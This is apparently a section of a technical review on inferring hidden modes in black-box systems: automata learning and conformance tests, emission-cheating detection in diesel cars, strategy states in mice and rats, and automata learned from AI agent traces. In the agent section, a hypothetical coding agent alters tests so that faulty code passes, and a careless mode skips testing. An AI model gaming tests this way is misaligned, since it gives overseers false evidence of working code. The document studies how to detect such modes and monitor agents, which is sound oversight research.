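Drift is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent's refusal rate rises steadily from 5% to 60% over a long log. A two-mode model will represent this as a single switch from a low rate to a high one, and will fit far better than a constant rate. The test will wrongly support two modes if the simulated logs have a constant rate, because almost none of them will show such an improvement. Many of them will show it if they include the drift. The same problem arises with smooth nonlinear systems when the learner allows only linear rules.

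The investigator should also run the procedure on simulated systems that do have two modes, since a procedure that always reported one mode would never raise a false alarm but would miss every second mode.

### Conformance testing

If the learned model is a finite-state machine and the investigator can query the system, the investigator can use the model to choose tests. Passing these tests can't guarantee that the model is correct without some assumption about the system. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that a system could match the model for as many inputs as the longest test contains and then behave differently.

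The best-known method, the W-method, assumes a limit on the number of states. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write its set of tests as

$$P\cdot I^{\leq k+1}\cdot W .$$

Each test joins three input sequences. The first comes from $P$, which contains a sequence that takes the model to each of its states, including the empty sequence for the starting state. The second is any sequence of up to $k+1$ inputs. The third checks which state the device has reached, and comes from $W$, which contains enough sequences to tell all the model's states apart. If the device has at most $k$ more states than the model and passes every test, it gives the same outputs as the model for every possible input sequence.

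The two-state thermostat model that L\* learned earlier shows how the bound matters. $P$ contains the empty sequence and "cold", which leads to the second state, and $W$ contains "mild", which tells the two states apart. Removing tests that are prefixes of longer ones leaves 45 tests for $k=2$ and 135 for $k=3$. The box with the safety lock has five states, three more than the model. It passes all 45 tests for $k=2$ because none contains three hot readings in a row followed by a cold one. The tests for $k=3$ include that sequence and expose the error.

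Each increase in $k$ multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of inputs, which is three here but would be 100 for a device with 100 commands. Vaandrager and Melse also argue that a small $k$ is usually unrealistic for a black box, because one extra yes-or-no variable in the software can double the number of states.

They prove, however, that the W-method's guarantee extends to any device whose states are all at most $k$ inputs away from a state that some sequence in $P$ reaches. For the thermostat model and $k=3$, this includes devices with as many as 67 states. The guarantee still does not cover a mode that requires a long trigger. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to some nondeterministic and weighted automata, for which the original version gives no guarantee.

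Random testing is a common substitute for an equivalence query. By the earlier calculation for unseen modes, if 300 independent random sequences all agree with the model, the investigator can be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than 1% of such sequences, however many states the device has. The guarantee concerns the error rate on sequences drawn from the chosen distribution, not every possible sequence. If the safety lock required ten hot readings in a row, only about one in 7,700 random 20-reading sequences would contain them. A model without the lock would very probably pass all 300 tests, and the statistical guarantee would still be correct.

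The randomised W-method samples tests with the three-part structure above, which concentrates testing on sequences that could reveal a new state. Kruger and colleagues also leave out inputs that seem irrelevant. In their coffee-machine example, removing two such inputs from the middle part reduces the suite from 112 tests to 12. The smaller suite can miss an error if those inputs do matter, so they alternate between several reduced suites and favour those that have already produced counterexamples. The gains were limited on small and medium-sized models, but the approach could learn large industrial models that earlier methods could not.

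### Reachset conformance

A model with noisy, continuous outputs cannot be expected to match the system exactly, so it can instead predict a set of possible outputs at each time step. The model is reachset-conformant if each set contains every output that the system can produce at that step. For example, if none of the sets predicted by a reachset-conformant model of a heated room includes 25 degrees, the room cannot reach that temperature.

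Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, start with an existing model and add uncertainty to its initial state and inputs. Their method then finds the smallest amount of uncertainty that accounts for all the recorded traces. If it adjusts $d$ quantities and uses $n$ traces, the expected probability that the model also covers a new trace is at least

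$$1-\frac{d}{n+1}.$$

For a pendulum with five adjustable quantities and 500 traces, this is 99%. A stronger result guarantees coverage of at least 95% unless the recorded traces were too unrepresentative, which has a chance of less than one in a million. Both results require independent traces from the conditions in which the model will operate, so they don't apply if those conditions change.

A model can cover every reading separately without reproducing a whole trace. Suppose a device always gives the same answer twice, either "on, on" or "off, off". A model that produces only "on, off" and "off, on" has the right set of possible answers at each step, but it can't produce either real sequence. Trace conformance is stricter than reachset conformance because it requires the model to reproduce complete output sequences. In Lützow and colleagues' pendulum tests, models fitted for reachset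 conformance covered 99% of unseen traces step by step but reproduced none in full.

Even trace conformance is weak evidence about a system's modes. A single-mode model in which the heating power can vary freely between zero and full can reproduce every trace of a thermostat. But it needs a much larger uncertainty set than a two-mode model, so comparing the sizes of these sets is more informative than checking conformance alone. Lützow and colleagues' method requires smooth equations, which excludes abrupt guards, though they cite earlier work on reachset conformance for hybrid models.

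### HAutLearn, a worked case

*A Framework for Identification and Validation of Affine Hybrid Automata from Input-Output Traces* (Yang, Beg and colleagues, 2021) describes HAutLearn, a tool that combines identification and validation. HAutLearn cuts traces at abrupt changes and finds all the linear rules that fit each segment within a preset error. It groups segments whose sets of rules overlap and fits one equation to each group. It then looks for flat boundaries that pass close to many of the changepoints, ignoring outliers, and uses these boundaries as the guards. Finally, it merges equivalent modes and removes doubtful transitions.

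Yang and colleagues validated their method on automata they already knew. They simulated each one, learned a new automaton from the traces, and converted it into the same format as the original. They could then compare the states that the two automata can reach, as well as their traces. Two traces are close, with tolerances $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$, if every point on either one has a counterpart on the other that is at most $\tau$ away in time and $\varepsilon$ away in value. Allowing for error in time as well as in value keeps a slightly late switch from producing a huge error in value.

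| System | Length of trace (s) | $\tau$ (s) | $\varepsilon$ | Learning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object moving across a grid | 1.8 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 11,157 |
| Three rooms sharing a heater | 40 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 8,866 |
| Voltage converter | 0.02 | 0.0015 | 0.17 | 65 |
| Convoy of vehicles | 10 | 0.0000 | 0.1265 | 54 |

Each system's $\varepsilon$ is in its own units, so the values can't be compared across rows. Yang and colleagues note that $\tau$ tends to grow with trace length, because timing errors accumulate with each switch, and they know of few effective remedies. The model of the three rooms has six modes but only four different equations. HAutLearn keeps modes with the same equation separate if merging them would leave the next mode ambiguous.

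On a room with one heater, HAutLearn recovered an automaton similar to the original, while HySynth produced one with 40 modes and 71 transitions. HySynth's modes allow only constant rates of change, so it needs many of them to follow a curve. Its simulated traces also stopped early, because the model reached the limit of a mode with no transition out. Despite HySynth's guarantee for the recorded data, its automaton did not reproduce the system's behaviour in free simulation.

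These results show that HAutLearn can recover several known systems with linear rules. Yang and colleagues chose its settings separately for each system, and the error tolerance for grouping segments varied by a factor of 400. Every test system had more than one mode, so the tests didn't measure how often HAutLearn would report modes that aren't there.

### What a report of discovered modes should contain

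An investigator who claims to have found modes in a black box should report at least four results:

- The free-simulation error on whole held-out traces, alongside the error of the best single-mode model on the same traces. If the switching is random, the likelihood of the held-out traces can replace the simulation error.
- The proportion of simulated single-mode logs in which the same procedure found several modes, with a description of the noise and drift in those logs.
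- The agreement between the modes found in repeated runs with different random starts, settings and subsets of the traces. If a mode appears in only some of the runs, it may be a product of the search.
- An experiment that switches the mode on demand. The investigator applies the suspected trigger at randomly chosen times, and applies a similar but irrelevant input at others. If the heater comes on whenever someone cools the sensor to 18 degrees, and does not when they cool it only to 19, the guard is on temperature and not on a timer.

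## Have hidden modes been found in cars and animals?

In autumn 2015, investigators began to find diesel cars whose software cleaned the exhaust properly in the official laboratory test but less well on the road. Millions of cars had such software. Computer scientists have since tried to detect it from outside by driving slightly altered versions of the official test. Neuroscientists have looked for hidden modes in mice and rats, but an animal has no official test to compare with, so they fit models to long records of its choices. In both cases, behaviour clearly changes, but the evidence that it switches between a few fixed rules is weaker.

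### Defining clean software

Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues (2016), in *Facets of Software Doping*, call software "doped" if its manufacturer has hidden a function in it that works against the interests of the user or society. Their example is a toy emission controller, which reads the throttle position and calculates how much urea solution to inject into the exhaust to reduce nitrogen oxides (NOx). The doped version uses the proper formula only for throttle positions that occur in the official test, and a different formula for all others. This controller has no persistent mode, because its response depends only on the current throttle position.

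A rule that covers only the official test misses this controller, which behaves well on every test input. Barthe and colleagues therefore also cover inputs within a "reasonable distance" of the standard ones, and require the output for these to stay reasonably close to the standard output. They leave the manufacturer's intentions out of the definition because intentions are hard to establish.

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a formal version called robust cleanness. It requires a contract that lists the standard inputs, defines a distance $d_{\text{In}}$ between inputs and a distance $d_{\text{Out}}$ between outputs, and sets a limit on each, $\kappa_i$ and $\kappa_o$. Let $i$ be a standard input sequence with output $o$, and let $i'$ be any other input sequence, with output $o'$. If the system always gives the same output for the same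 input, it is robustly clean when, for every time $k$,

$$d_{\text{In}}(i_j,i'_j)\le\kappa_i\ \text{ for all } j\le k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_{\text{Out}}(o_k,o'_k)\le\kappa_o .$$

The requirement no longer applies once the new input differs too much from the standard one. Barthe and colleagues justify this limit with the example of a battery that blocks charging when an unfamiliar charger supplies a dangerously high current.

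If the same input can lead to different outputs, every output that is possible under one input must have a close counterpart among those possible under the other. A single test shows only one of the possible outputs, so passing any number of tests can't fully confirm that a system meets this requirement. Biewer and colleagues prove that a robustly clean system passes every test their algorithm can generate, so a failed test is evidence of a violation.

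### Driving the official test slightly wrong

For diesel cars in the European Union, the standard input was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a fixed 1,180-second speed profile made up of four repetitions of an urban cycle and then a faster stretch. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed the profile and an instrument measured the exhaust gases. Because this was the only cycle used to test exhaust cleaning, software could easily recognise it.

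In their contract, Biewer and colleagues allowed the speed to differ from the standard drive by up to 15 km/h at any moment, and the total NOx to differ by up to 180 milligrams per kilometre. The NOx limit is generous, since the legal maximum for this class of car was 80. They tested a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine. To reduce NOx, a software-controlled valve feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. This can reduce performance, which gives a manufacturer a motive to feed back less exhaust outside the test.

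The car emitted 180 mg/km on the official cycle. When the driver accelerated harder in one phase of each urban cycle, at 1.5 instead of 0.94 metres per second squared, the figure rose only to 204, well within the contract. The third drive added a small wave to the official speed,

$$v(t)=\max\{0,\ \text{NEDC}(t)+5\sin(0.5t)\},$$

so that the target speed rose and fell by up to 5 km/h about every 13 seconds. The car then emitted 584 mg/km, more than three times the reference. Its carbon dioxide emissions fell from 189 to 182 grams per kilometre, so extra fuel consumption doesn't explain the increase, although frequent acceleration can raise NOx in other ways.

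*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of the same model of car under conditions closer to the official procedure, which includes a preparatory drive and then at least six hours of cooling at 20 to 30 degrees. The tests repeated the wave cycle and added two new ones. One changed the order of the speed phases within each urban cycle, and the other ran the whole NEDC twice without a break.

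A human driver can't follow any of these cycles exactly. Someone who brakes two seconds late may briefly be 20 km/h too fast, which puts the drive outside the contract, so it passes by default. Biewer and colleagues therefore also allowed a tolerance in time when comparing the drives, using the same two-tolerance measure that Yang and colleagues used for HAutLearn. On one of the double drives, a tolerance of two seconds reduced the largest speed difference from 25 km/h to 10 km/h.

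| Drive | NOx (mg/km) | Largest speed difference, strict timing (km/h) | Verdict, strict timing | Verdict, 2–3 seconds' tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official cycle, average of two | 182 | – | Reference | Reference |
| Reordered, first drive | 392 | 16 | Passes by default | Fails |
| Reordered, second drive | 316 | 11 | Passes | Passes |
| Repeated, first drive | 229, then 382 | 15 | Fails | Fails |
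| Repeated, second drive | 207, then 408 | 25 | Passes by default | Fails |
| Wave, first drive | 483 | 18 | Passes by default | Fails |
| Wave, second drive | 632 | 13 | Fails | Fails |

With the time tolerance, five of the six altered drives violate the contract. Biewer and colleagues used the recorded drives to work out how much tolerance each one needed, so the verdicts in the last column depend more on the data than they would if the tolerance had been fixed in advance. But two drives fail even with strict timing, and the second wave drive exceeds the reference by 450 mg/km, two and a half times the permitted difference.

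The reference is odd because the car's certified value is 60.8 mg/km, about a third of what it emitted on the official cycle. In the 2019 study, Biewer and colleagues attributed a similar mismatch to a lack of calibration and of the fine-tuning that manufacturers do for the official test. The contract avoids this problem by comparing measurements of the same car on the same equipment.

### What triggered the change

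In the reordered drives, NOx stayed close to the reference during the urban part, where the order had changed, and rose in the final fast stretch, where the speeds matched the official cycle. This resembles the experiment with pairs of input histories that start differently but end the same way. The different NOx levels in the final stretch indicate that the urban part had a lasting effect on the car. The cause could be a software mode or a physical after-effect. Exhaust-cleaning systems sometimes go through regeneration phases, which start at times an outside observer can't predict and make individual drives harder to compare. Biewer and colleagues consider a physical explanation very unlikely.

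Both halves of the repeated cycle had the same target speeds, so a trigger based only on current speed would have produced similar emissions in each. But emissions in the second half were 1.7 times as high as in the first on one drive and twice as high on the other. The engine was cold when the first half began and hot when the second did. According to Biewer and colleagues, many common cleaning techniques need a hot engine and none needs a cold one, so the second half should have been cleaner. They suggest that the software may respond to engine temperature or elapsed time, and note that a timer counting down from 1,180 seconds would be enough.

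A further experiment could separate these two possible triggers, which present the same problem as the thermostat and the fixed timer. The tester could warm up the engine, switch it off, restart it at once and drive a single NEDC. Emissions should be low if the trigger is a timer that restarts with the engine, and high if it is temperature.

Detection depended on the official test, which gave the testers a precise reference and a good idea of what the software might be recognising. Emissions were also easy to measure. Without the physical argument about hot engines, the testers could have mistaken the higher emissions in the second half for the normal behaviour of a warm car.

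The tests don't show how many modes the software has, or that it has distinct modes at all. A car whose exhaust cleaning gradually worsened as the drive departed from the official cycle could also violate the contract. The evidence comes from two drives of each altered cycle in one car. It supports the conclusion that the car's emissions depended far more on the official test than the contract allows, but it doesn't identify a guard.

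### Searching for cycles that cars might fail

Biewer and colleagues designed their altered cycles by hand, using knowledge of how cars work. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) automated the search. Since driving thousands of cycles on rollers is impractical, they first built a model of each car's emissions from recorded road trips. For any speed and acceleration, the model predicts the average NOx recorded at similar values. The search then makes random changes to the NEDC, keeping within 15 km/h of it, and looks for a cycle that minimises

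$$R=\kappa_o-|o_{\text{NEDC}}-o| ,$$

where $o_{\text{NEDC}}$ and $o$ are the predicted emissions on the official and altered cycles. A negative $R$ means that the car would violate the contract. The search always keeps a change that lowers $R$, and occasionally keeps one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck.

They applied this to two Audi A6 diesels. The 2020 car had predicted emissions of 86 mg/km on the NEDC and an allowed difference of 88 mg/km. The search found a cycle with predicted emissions of 182 mg/km, which gives $R=-8$. Its 2021 successor had predicted emissions of 9 mg/km and an allowed difference of 40 mg/km, and the worst cycle after 100 searches reached only 11 mg/km.

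Nobody drove these cycles in the study, so the results are predictions. The emission model uses only the current speed and acceleration, so it can't represent a trigger based on engine temperature or elapsed time. It would predict the same emissions for both halves of a repeated NEDC, and a search that relies on it could miss the kind of trigger that the Nissan tests suggested. Biewer and colleagues propose driving each suspicious cycle in the real car and using the result to improve the model.

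Regulators have since replaced the NEDC with a newer laboratory cycle and added tests on public roads. The laboratory test still uses a single cycle, but road tests are harder for software to detect because they look much more like ordinary driving.

### Mice that change strategy

A mouse doing a perceptual task sometimes gets an easy trial wrong. It may make occasional errors at random, or it may pay attention for a while and then stop. As with the agent that refused some requests, we can tell these two explanations apart only by looking at the order of the errors.

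The GLM-HMM is a model designed to detect such changes. It is a hidden Markov model in which each hidden state has its own logistic regression, a kind of generalised linear model (GLM), for predicting the animal's choice. If the mouse must choose left or right, the probability of choosing right on trial $t$ in state $k$ is

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid x_t,\ s_t=k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_k\cdot x_t}} ,$$

where $x_t$ contains the stimulus, recent history and a constant, and $w_k$ contains that state's weights. The weight on the constant is the state's bias towards one side.

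Suppose a clear stimulus counts as 1 on the right and $-1$ on the left. In an engaged state with a stimulus weight of 4 and a bias of 0.5, the mouse chooses right on 99% of trials with the stimulus on the right and 3% of trials with it on the left. In a right-biased state with a stimulus weight of 1 and a bias of 2, the figures are 95% and 73%. The mouse still responds to the stimulus in this state, but gives it much less weight.

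In 2022, Zoe Ashwood, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues used this model to argue that trained mice alternate between an engaged strategy and several biased ones, each lasting for tens to hundreds of trials. Many errors on easy trials would then come from periods when the mouse was using a biased strategy. Later work has linked the hidden states to measurements outside the model. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow, 2025) cites studies that relate the states to arousal and to movements the task doesn't require, and others showing that mice rely on different neural circuits in different states.

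Mohammadi and colleagues asked what makes a mouse switch. They used data from the International Brain Laboratory, in which mice turn a wheel to report whether a striped pattern is on the left or right of a screen and receive water if they are correct. Each session begins with 90 trials in which both sides are equally likely. The remaining trials come in blocks of 20 to 100, and within each block the pattern appears on one side 80% of the time. The more likely side alternates from block to block, without any signal to the mouse.

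Their model lets the chance of a switch depend on recent events. The probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ is proportional to

$$\exp(B_{ij}+r_j\cdot h_t),$$

where $B_{ij}$ is a baseline for that pair of states, $h_t$ summarises recent choices, stimuli and rewards, and $r_j$ contains the weights for entering state $j$. Like the recurrent model of Linderman and colleagues, it can therefore look for what triggers a switch as well as when one happens.

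They fitted the model to 37 mice and hundreds of thousands of trials, and tested it on sessions left out of the fit. They settled on four states, two engaged and two biased. Each pair had one state favouring the left and one favouring the right. The four-state model predicted choices much better than a one-state model. Adding a fifth state improved the predictions slightly, but they kept four because those states were easier to interpret. Fitting the model to each mouse separately gave similar states for most mice.

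The states were fairly short, with median expected dwell times of about 15 trials in the left engaged state, 10 in the right engaged state, 10 in the left-biased state and 12 in the right-biased state. Mice spent about 72% of their trials in states that favoured the more common side, and took a median of nine trials to enter such a state after a new block began. Even a biased state is useful when it favours the more common side. With the illustrative weights above, a mouse in the right-biased state would be correct on about 82% of clear trials in a right-hand block, but only 41% in a left-hand one.

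Recent choices and stimuli on one side predicted a move to a state that favoured that side, and recent rewards predicted a move from an engaged state to a biased one. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that mice disengage when they have drunk enough. However, the best version of the model used only the last few trials, with a time constant of 4, and thirst presumably changes much more slowly. A run of rewards might instead encourage a mouse to keep choosing the side that has been rewarded. The effect of the blocks is easier to interpret, because the experimenters set them without regard to the mouse's behaviour, whereas the rewards depended on the mouse's choices.

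Letting recent events influence the switches improved the predictions by about 0.015 bits per trial. Over 4,000 trials, this makes the observed choices about $2^{60}$ times more probable, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out. On a typical trial, however, it raises the probability assigned to the mouse's choice by only about 1%. As with BIC on long logs, a slight misfit in the simpler model could produce evidence this strong.

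### Adding reaction times

A GLM-HMM uses only the choices, so it can't tell a quick guess from a slow decision that leads to the same answer. Senne, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a rival model that also uses reaction times, described in *Diurnal rhythms of choice*. Each hidden state contains a drift diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, each corresponding to a choice. ("Drift" here means this accumulation within a single decision, not a slow change in behaviour.) The states can differ in how fast evidence accumulates, how much evidence the animal needs, which side it favours at the start, and how much of the reaction time is not spent deciding.

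Senne and colleagues housed 18 rats in chambers where the animals could do a task at any time of day or night, and recorded 562,645 trials over weeks to months. Two lights flickered at different rates, and a rat earned a reward by choosing the side with more flashes. Predictions on held-out trials improved with each extra state for every rat and levelled off at three or four states. No number was clearly best, so they chose four.

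In one representative rat, the model found a "patient" state with slow, accurate decisions, two "impulsive" states with faster, less accurate ones, and a state close to noise that covered less than 1% of trials. The patient state was most common in the dark, and one impulsive state dominated while the lights were on. Across all rats, the least accurate states were most common around feeding time and the most accurate state was most common at night.

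The link with feeding and lighting suggests that the states reflect something real about the rats' day, but it doesn't show that they are all internal. Senne and colleagues trained six other rats at a fixed time of day and varied only the room lighting, which changed the rats' accuracy and how quickly they accumulated evidence. Some of the difference between day and night could therefore come from how easily a rat can see the flashing lights, which is a change in its input.

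### Could the states be slow drift?

An animal's behaviour may also change gradually, for example as it tires or loses its thirst. PsyTrack, an alternative to the GLM-HMM, represents this by letting each weight change slightly from one trial to the next:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta_t ,$$

where $\eta_t$ is a small random step. There are no states in this model. If it is right, a GLM-HMM will still find states, because it has to approximate the moving weights with a few fixed sets.

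The pattern of improvement can look just like the pattern that researchers use to choose the number of states. Suppose that a bias drifts slowly and spends equal time at every value between $-1$ and 1. A model with $K$ evenly spaced states leaves an average squared error of

$$\frac{1}{3K^2} .$$

Compared with one state, two states remove 75% of the error, three remove 89%, four remove 94% and five remove 96%. Although the bias has no states, the fit improves rapidly and then levels off at three or four states, much as it did for the rats.

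The mouse task is particularly open to this objection because the task itself switches. A mouse might simply keep a running estimate of how often the pattern appears on the right. When a left-hand block gives way to a right-hand one, the true frequency jumps from 20% to 80%, but the estimate climbs gradually. If it gives most weight to the last 13 or so trials, its average after $n$ trials is

$$0.8-0.6\,e^{-n/13} ,$$

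which passes 50% after nine trials. That matches the median delay that Mohammadi and colleagues found, so the delay can't distinguish a sudden change of strategy from a gradual change of estimate.

Mohammadi and colleagues reply that models like PsyTrack mainly describe learning during training, whereas their mice had already learned the task. They present the two approaches as complementary, with the GLM-HMM capturing abrupt changes of strategy. Training removes one source of drift, but a trained mouse can still become tired or less thirsty, and it must still keep track of the blocks.

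A better reply is that the states recur. Similar states appear in most of the mice, and the rats' states come back day after day, whereas a weight that wanders at random would not be expected to keep returning to the same few values. Recurrence is weaker evidence against a smooth daily rhythm or a running estimate of the block, since both also return to the same values.

Senne and colleagues found that their model usually assigned a probability close to 1 to a single state at a time. It also reproduced how closely reaction times up to 18 trials apart resembled each other. Both results show that behaviour persists from trial to trial, but slow drift also produces persistence. If a drifting weight stays near one state's fixed value for many trials, the model will assign those trials to that state with high probability.

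The links to arousal and neural circuits show that the states are more than a convenient way to describe the data. But arousal can vary continuously, so a correlation with it doesn't show that the states are discrete.

Four states also don't seem to capture all the variation. In one mouse, whose sessions averaged 821 trials, about 63% of sessions had more than 40 switches and 18% had fewer than ten. A mouse that always switched about once every 15 trials would almost never have a session with fewer than ten, so something slower seems to affect the switching too. An animal could have distinct strategies and also drift within them.

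Researchers could fit a drifting model and a state model to the same animals and compare their predictions on whole held-out sessions. This would be a more direct test than comparing a four-state model with a one-state model. They could also run the null test described earlier on simulated animals whose weights drift smoothly.

Researchers could also use a measurement that the model doesn't, such as pupil size. They could average it over the trials before and after each inferred switch, and do the same for simulated animals in which pupil size follows a drifting weight. A much sharper change in the real animals than in the simulated ones would be evidence of a true switch.

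## Can automata be learned from the traces of AI agents?

An AI agent built on a language model does a task by calling software tools and reading their output. Its trace consists of text and commands, and two runs of the same task rarely match word for word. A learning algorithm that treated every message as a separate symbol would find almost no repetition, so the investigator first has to map the messages to a small set of symbols. Control engineers can usually skip this step because sensors such as thermometers already produce numbers.

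The abstraction determines which modes can appear in the learned automaton. Suppose a coding agent sometimes repairs a faulty program and sometimes alters the tests so that the faulty program passes. If every change to a file becomes the symbol "edit", both behaviours can produce the sequence "read, edit, test, submit", and no algorithm can recover the difference. Separate symbols for editing the program and editing the tests would show the difference in a single run. But if every file had its own symbol, most transitions would occur too rarely to estimate their probabilities.

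Learning state machines from samples of behaviour goes back at least to 1972, when Biermann and Feldman introduced k-tails, which merges states whose next $k$ events agree. In 2023, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues combined automata learning with reinforcement learning for agents that see only part of their environment. Their automata modelled the environment, whereas the work below, from 2025 and 2026, models the agent's behaviour, usually together with the environment's replies.

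### Symbols chosen by a language model

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the symbols. The agent studied tests the security of computers, and it ran 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines, with at most 20 steps per run. For each machine, the language model read the records, proposed categories for the agent's actions and the computer's replies, and merged categories with similar meanings. It then labelled the action and the reply in each step. DeepSeek V4 Flash both powered the agent and did the labelling.

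Alergia, the state-merging algorithm described earlier, turned the 20 label sequences for each machine into a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition. One chain showed that after discovering the decisive weakness, the agent used it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. It also showed that the agent often issued malformed commands after looking up information about users. A single record might contain either behaviour, but wouldn't show how common it was.

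The full chains are hard to read, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also simplified them. They reduced one chain from 57 states to seven by keeping only the shortest paths to success. They reduced another from 41 states to seven by keeping the most probable transitions and merging states that lead back to one another, but the merging hid a step that mattered for success.

Alergia can in principle find hidden modes, because it can keep two states with the same label separate if their futures differ. But each chain was learned from at most 400 steps, so the 57-state chain averaged about seven visits per state. With $\alpha=0.05$, as in the earlier example, Alergia's bound for two states with seven visits each is 1.03. Two frequencies can't differ by more than 1, so the test could never separate such states. Most of the 57 states therefore probably reflect different labels, not evidence of different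 futures. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report how well the chains predict held-out runs.

They did test whether the chains were useful by turning each one into hints for two smaller language models, which then attempted the same machines, five times each. The table gives the percentage of 60 runs that succeeded.

| Hints | Model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 14 billion parameters |
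|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Most common path to success | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| Short strategy | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Detailed strategy | 8.3 | 21.7 |
| One suggestion at a time | 28.3 | 38.3 |

In the most successful condition, a program followed the chain during the run and suggested one action at each step, so the small models didn't have to keep track of a longer plan. With these hints, the smaller model succeeded in 17 of its 20 attempts on four machines and in none of its attempts on the others.

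The test shows that the records contained reusable knowledge and that the chains preserved some of it. It is weaker evidence that the chains' states correspond to anything in the agent. The program also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends, which might have helped even without a chain. The test did not include a comparison with hints taken directly from the records.

### When the state is the last action

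Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use simple rules instead of a language model to assign each step a symbol. The symbol is usually the name of the tool the agent called, or a broader category of command. For one coding agent, they sorted 175 raw commands into seven categories.

Their algorithm starts with a prefix tree, like other state-merging methods, but it merges all states reached by the same symbol, without a statistical test. In the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two positions after "search" become one state, which creates a loop between searching and editing. The algorithm then drops transitions that occurred only once, unless a state has no other continuation.

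Each automaton has one state for each symbol in the abstraction, plus a starting state. Across 12 public datasets, which cover coding, web browsing, customer service and other tasks, the abstractions had between six and 42 symbols, so the automata had between seven and 43 states. The abstraction therefore determines the number of states, which does not measure how many modes the agents have.

Cho and colleagues measure fit by replaying traces through the automaton. If a trace has $T$ symbols and the automaton has a matching transition for $k$ of them, its replay fitness is

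$$\frac{k}{T}.$$

Average fitness on held-out traces was at least 0.997 on every dataset. An automaton that allowed everything would also score 1, so Cho and colleagues tested invalid traces too. On the eight datasets of real traces with usable outcome labels, the automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces. They were less sensitive to missing steps. When the team deleted one symbol from traces of a telecom support agent, 39% of the altered traces still replayed perfectly. The automata could therefore miss an agent that had begun to skip a check.

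High fitness also doesn't show that the abstraction is suitable or that the log is complete. The coding agent's automaton had a fitness of 1.000 with only two symbols. With the usual symbols, fitness on the same dataset reached 0.99 after 240 traces, but new kinds of command kept appearing until about 1,200 traces.

The more basic limitation is that Cho and colleagues' method can merge hidden modes. Suppose a coding agent has two modes, each lasting for a whole run, and makes equal numbers of edits in each. In the careful mode it runs the tests after 90% of its edits, and in the careless mode after 10%. Otherwise it makes another edit. Their method would give this agent a single "edit" state with a 50% chance of testing next. Under that model, the chance of ten untested edits in a row is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. The agent's real chance is about half of $0.9^{10}$, or 17%. The automaton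 would still replay every run perfectly, even though it averages the two modes into one that the agent never uses.

The order of the symbols is enough to separate the two "edit" states. The agent tests 18% of edits that follow an untested edit and 82% of those that follow a tested one. Alergia would keep the two states apart after about 20 visits to each. A hidden Markov model could find the same difference.

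Cho and colleagues also ran Alergia on their datasets, and it usually found more states. The last column gives their held-out score, explained below, for predicting which runs would fail.

| Traces | States, last action | States, Alergia | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-agent) | 25 | 35 | 0.799 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 25 | 149 | 0.903 |
| Desktop use (AgentNet) | 25 | 45 | 0.890 |
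| Desktop use (OSWorld) | 27 | 31 | 0.774 |
| Airline support (tau2-bench) | 18 | 23 | 0.864 |
| Retail support (tau2-bench) | 19 | 25 | 0.779 |
| Telecom support (tau2-bench) | 43 | 75 | 0.941 |
| Safety benchmark (ATBench) | 15 | 15 | 0.894 |

They treat Alergia's extra states as a disadvantage because each has fewer observations. Those states are the most interesting ones when looking for modes, because they may mark places where the same action leads to different later behaviour.

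An extra state need not be a mode of the agent, though. The web-browsing traces cover shopping, forums and maps, so different actions may follow a click just because the tasks differ. Abstracting the traces into symbols can also make memory necessary. In the SWE-agent traces, about half of the symbols are a general label for messages sent to the agent, which doesn't show what the agent did just before the message. Knowing the last symbol reduces the uncertainty about the next from 2.16 bits to 1.06, and knowing the last two reduces it to 0.80. Some of the second reduction may come from recovering the agent's last action.

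An investigator could separate the agent's modes from those of its surroundings by comparing runs of the same task and treating the computer's replies as inputs. IOAlergia, described earlier, already compares outputs separately for each input. ATLAS instead combines each action and reply in one label, so its chains describe the agent and the computer together.

### Predicting failure

Cho and colleagues also used their automata to predict which runs would fail. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their best AUROC was 0.941, on the telecom traces.

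Most of this predictive power came from features other than whether a trace fitted the automaton, since replay fitness alone scored about 0.5. The predictor also used how often the agent visited each state, how long its messages were there, how often errors occurred and how surprising each transition was. In a separate comparison on the telecom traces, a small neural network scored 0.962 using only action counts, trace length and the variety of actions, and 0.969 with features from the automaton. The gain was larger on the retail traces, from 0.747 to 0.800.

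A simple monitor based on the automaton did less well. On the SWE-agent traces, it stopped runs that repeated themselves too often, on average 32% of the way through. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught, was 0.904. Because 84% of the runs failed, flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

A failed run may be in the same mode as a successful one. Cho and colleagues built separate automata from successful and failed runs on tau2-bench, and the two automata had the same structure and differed only in how often each transition occurred.

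### One automaton for four models

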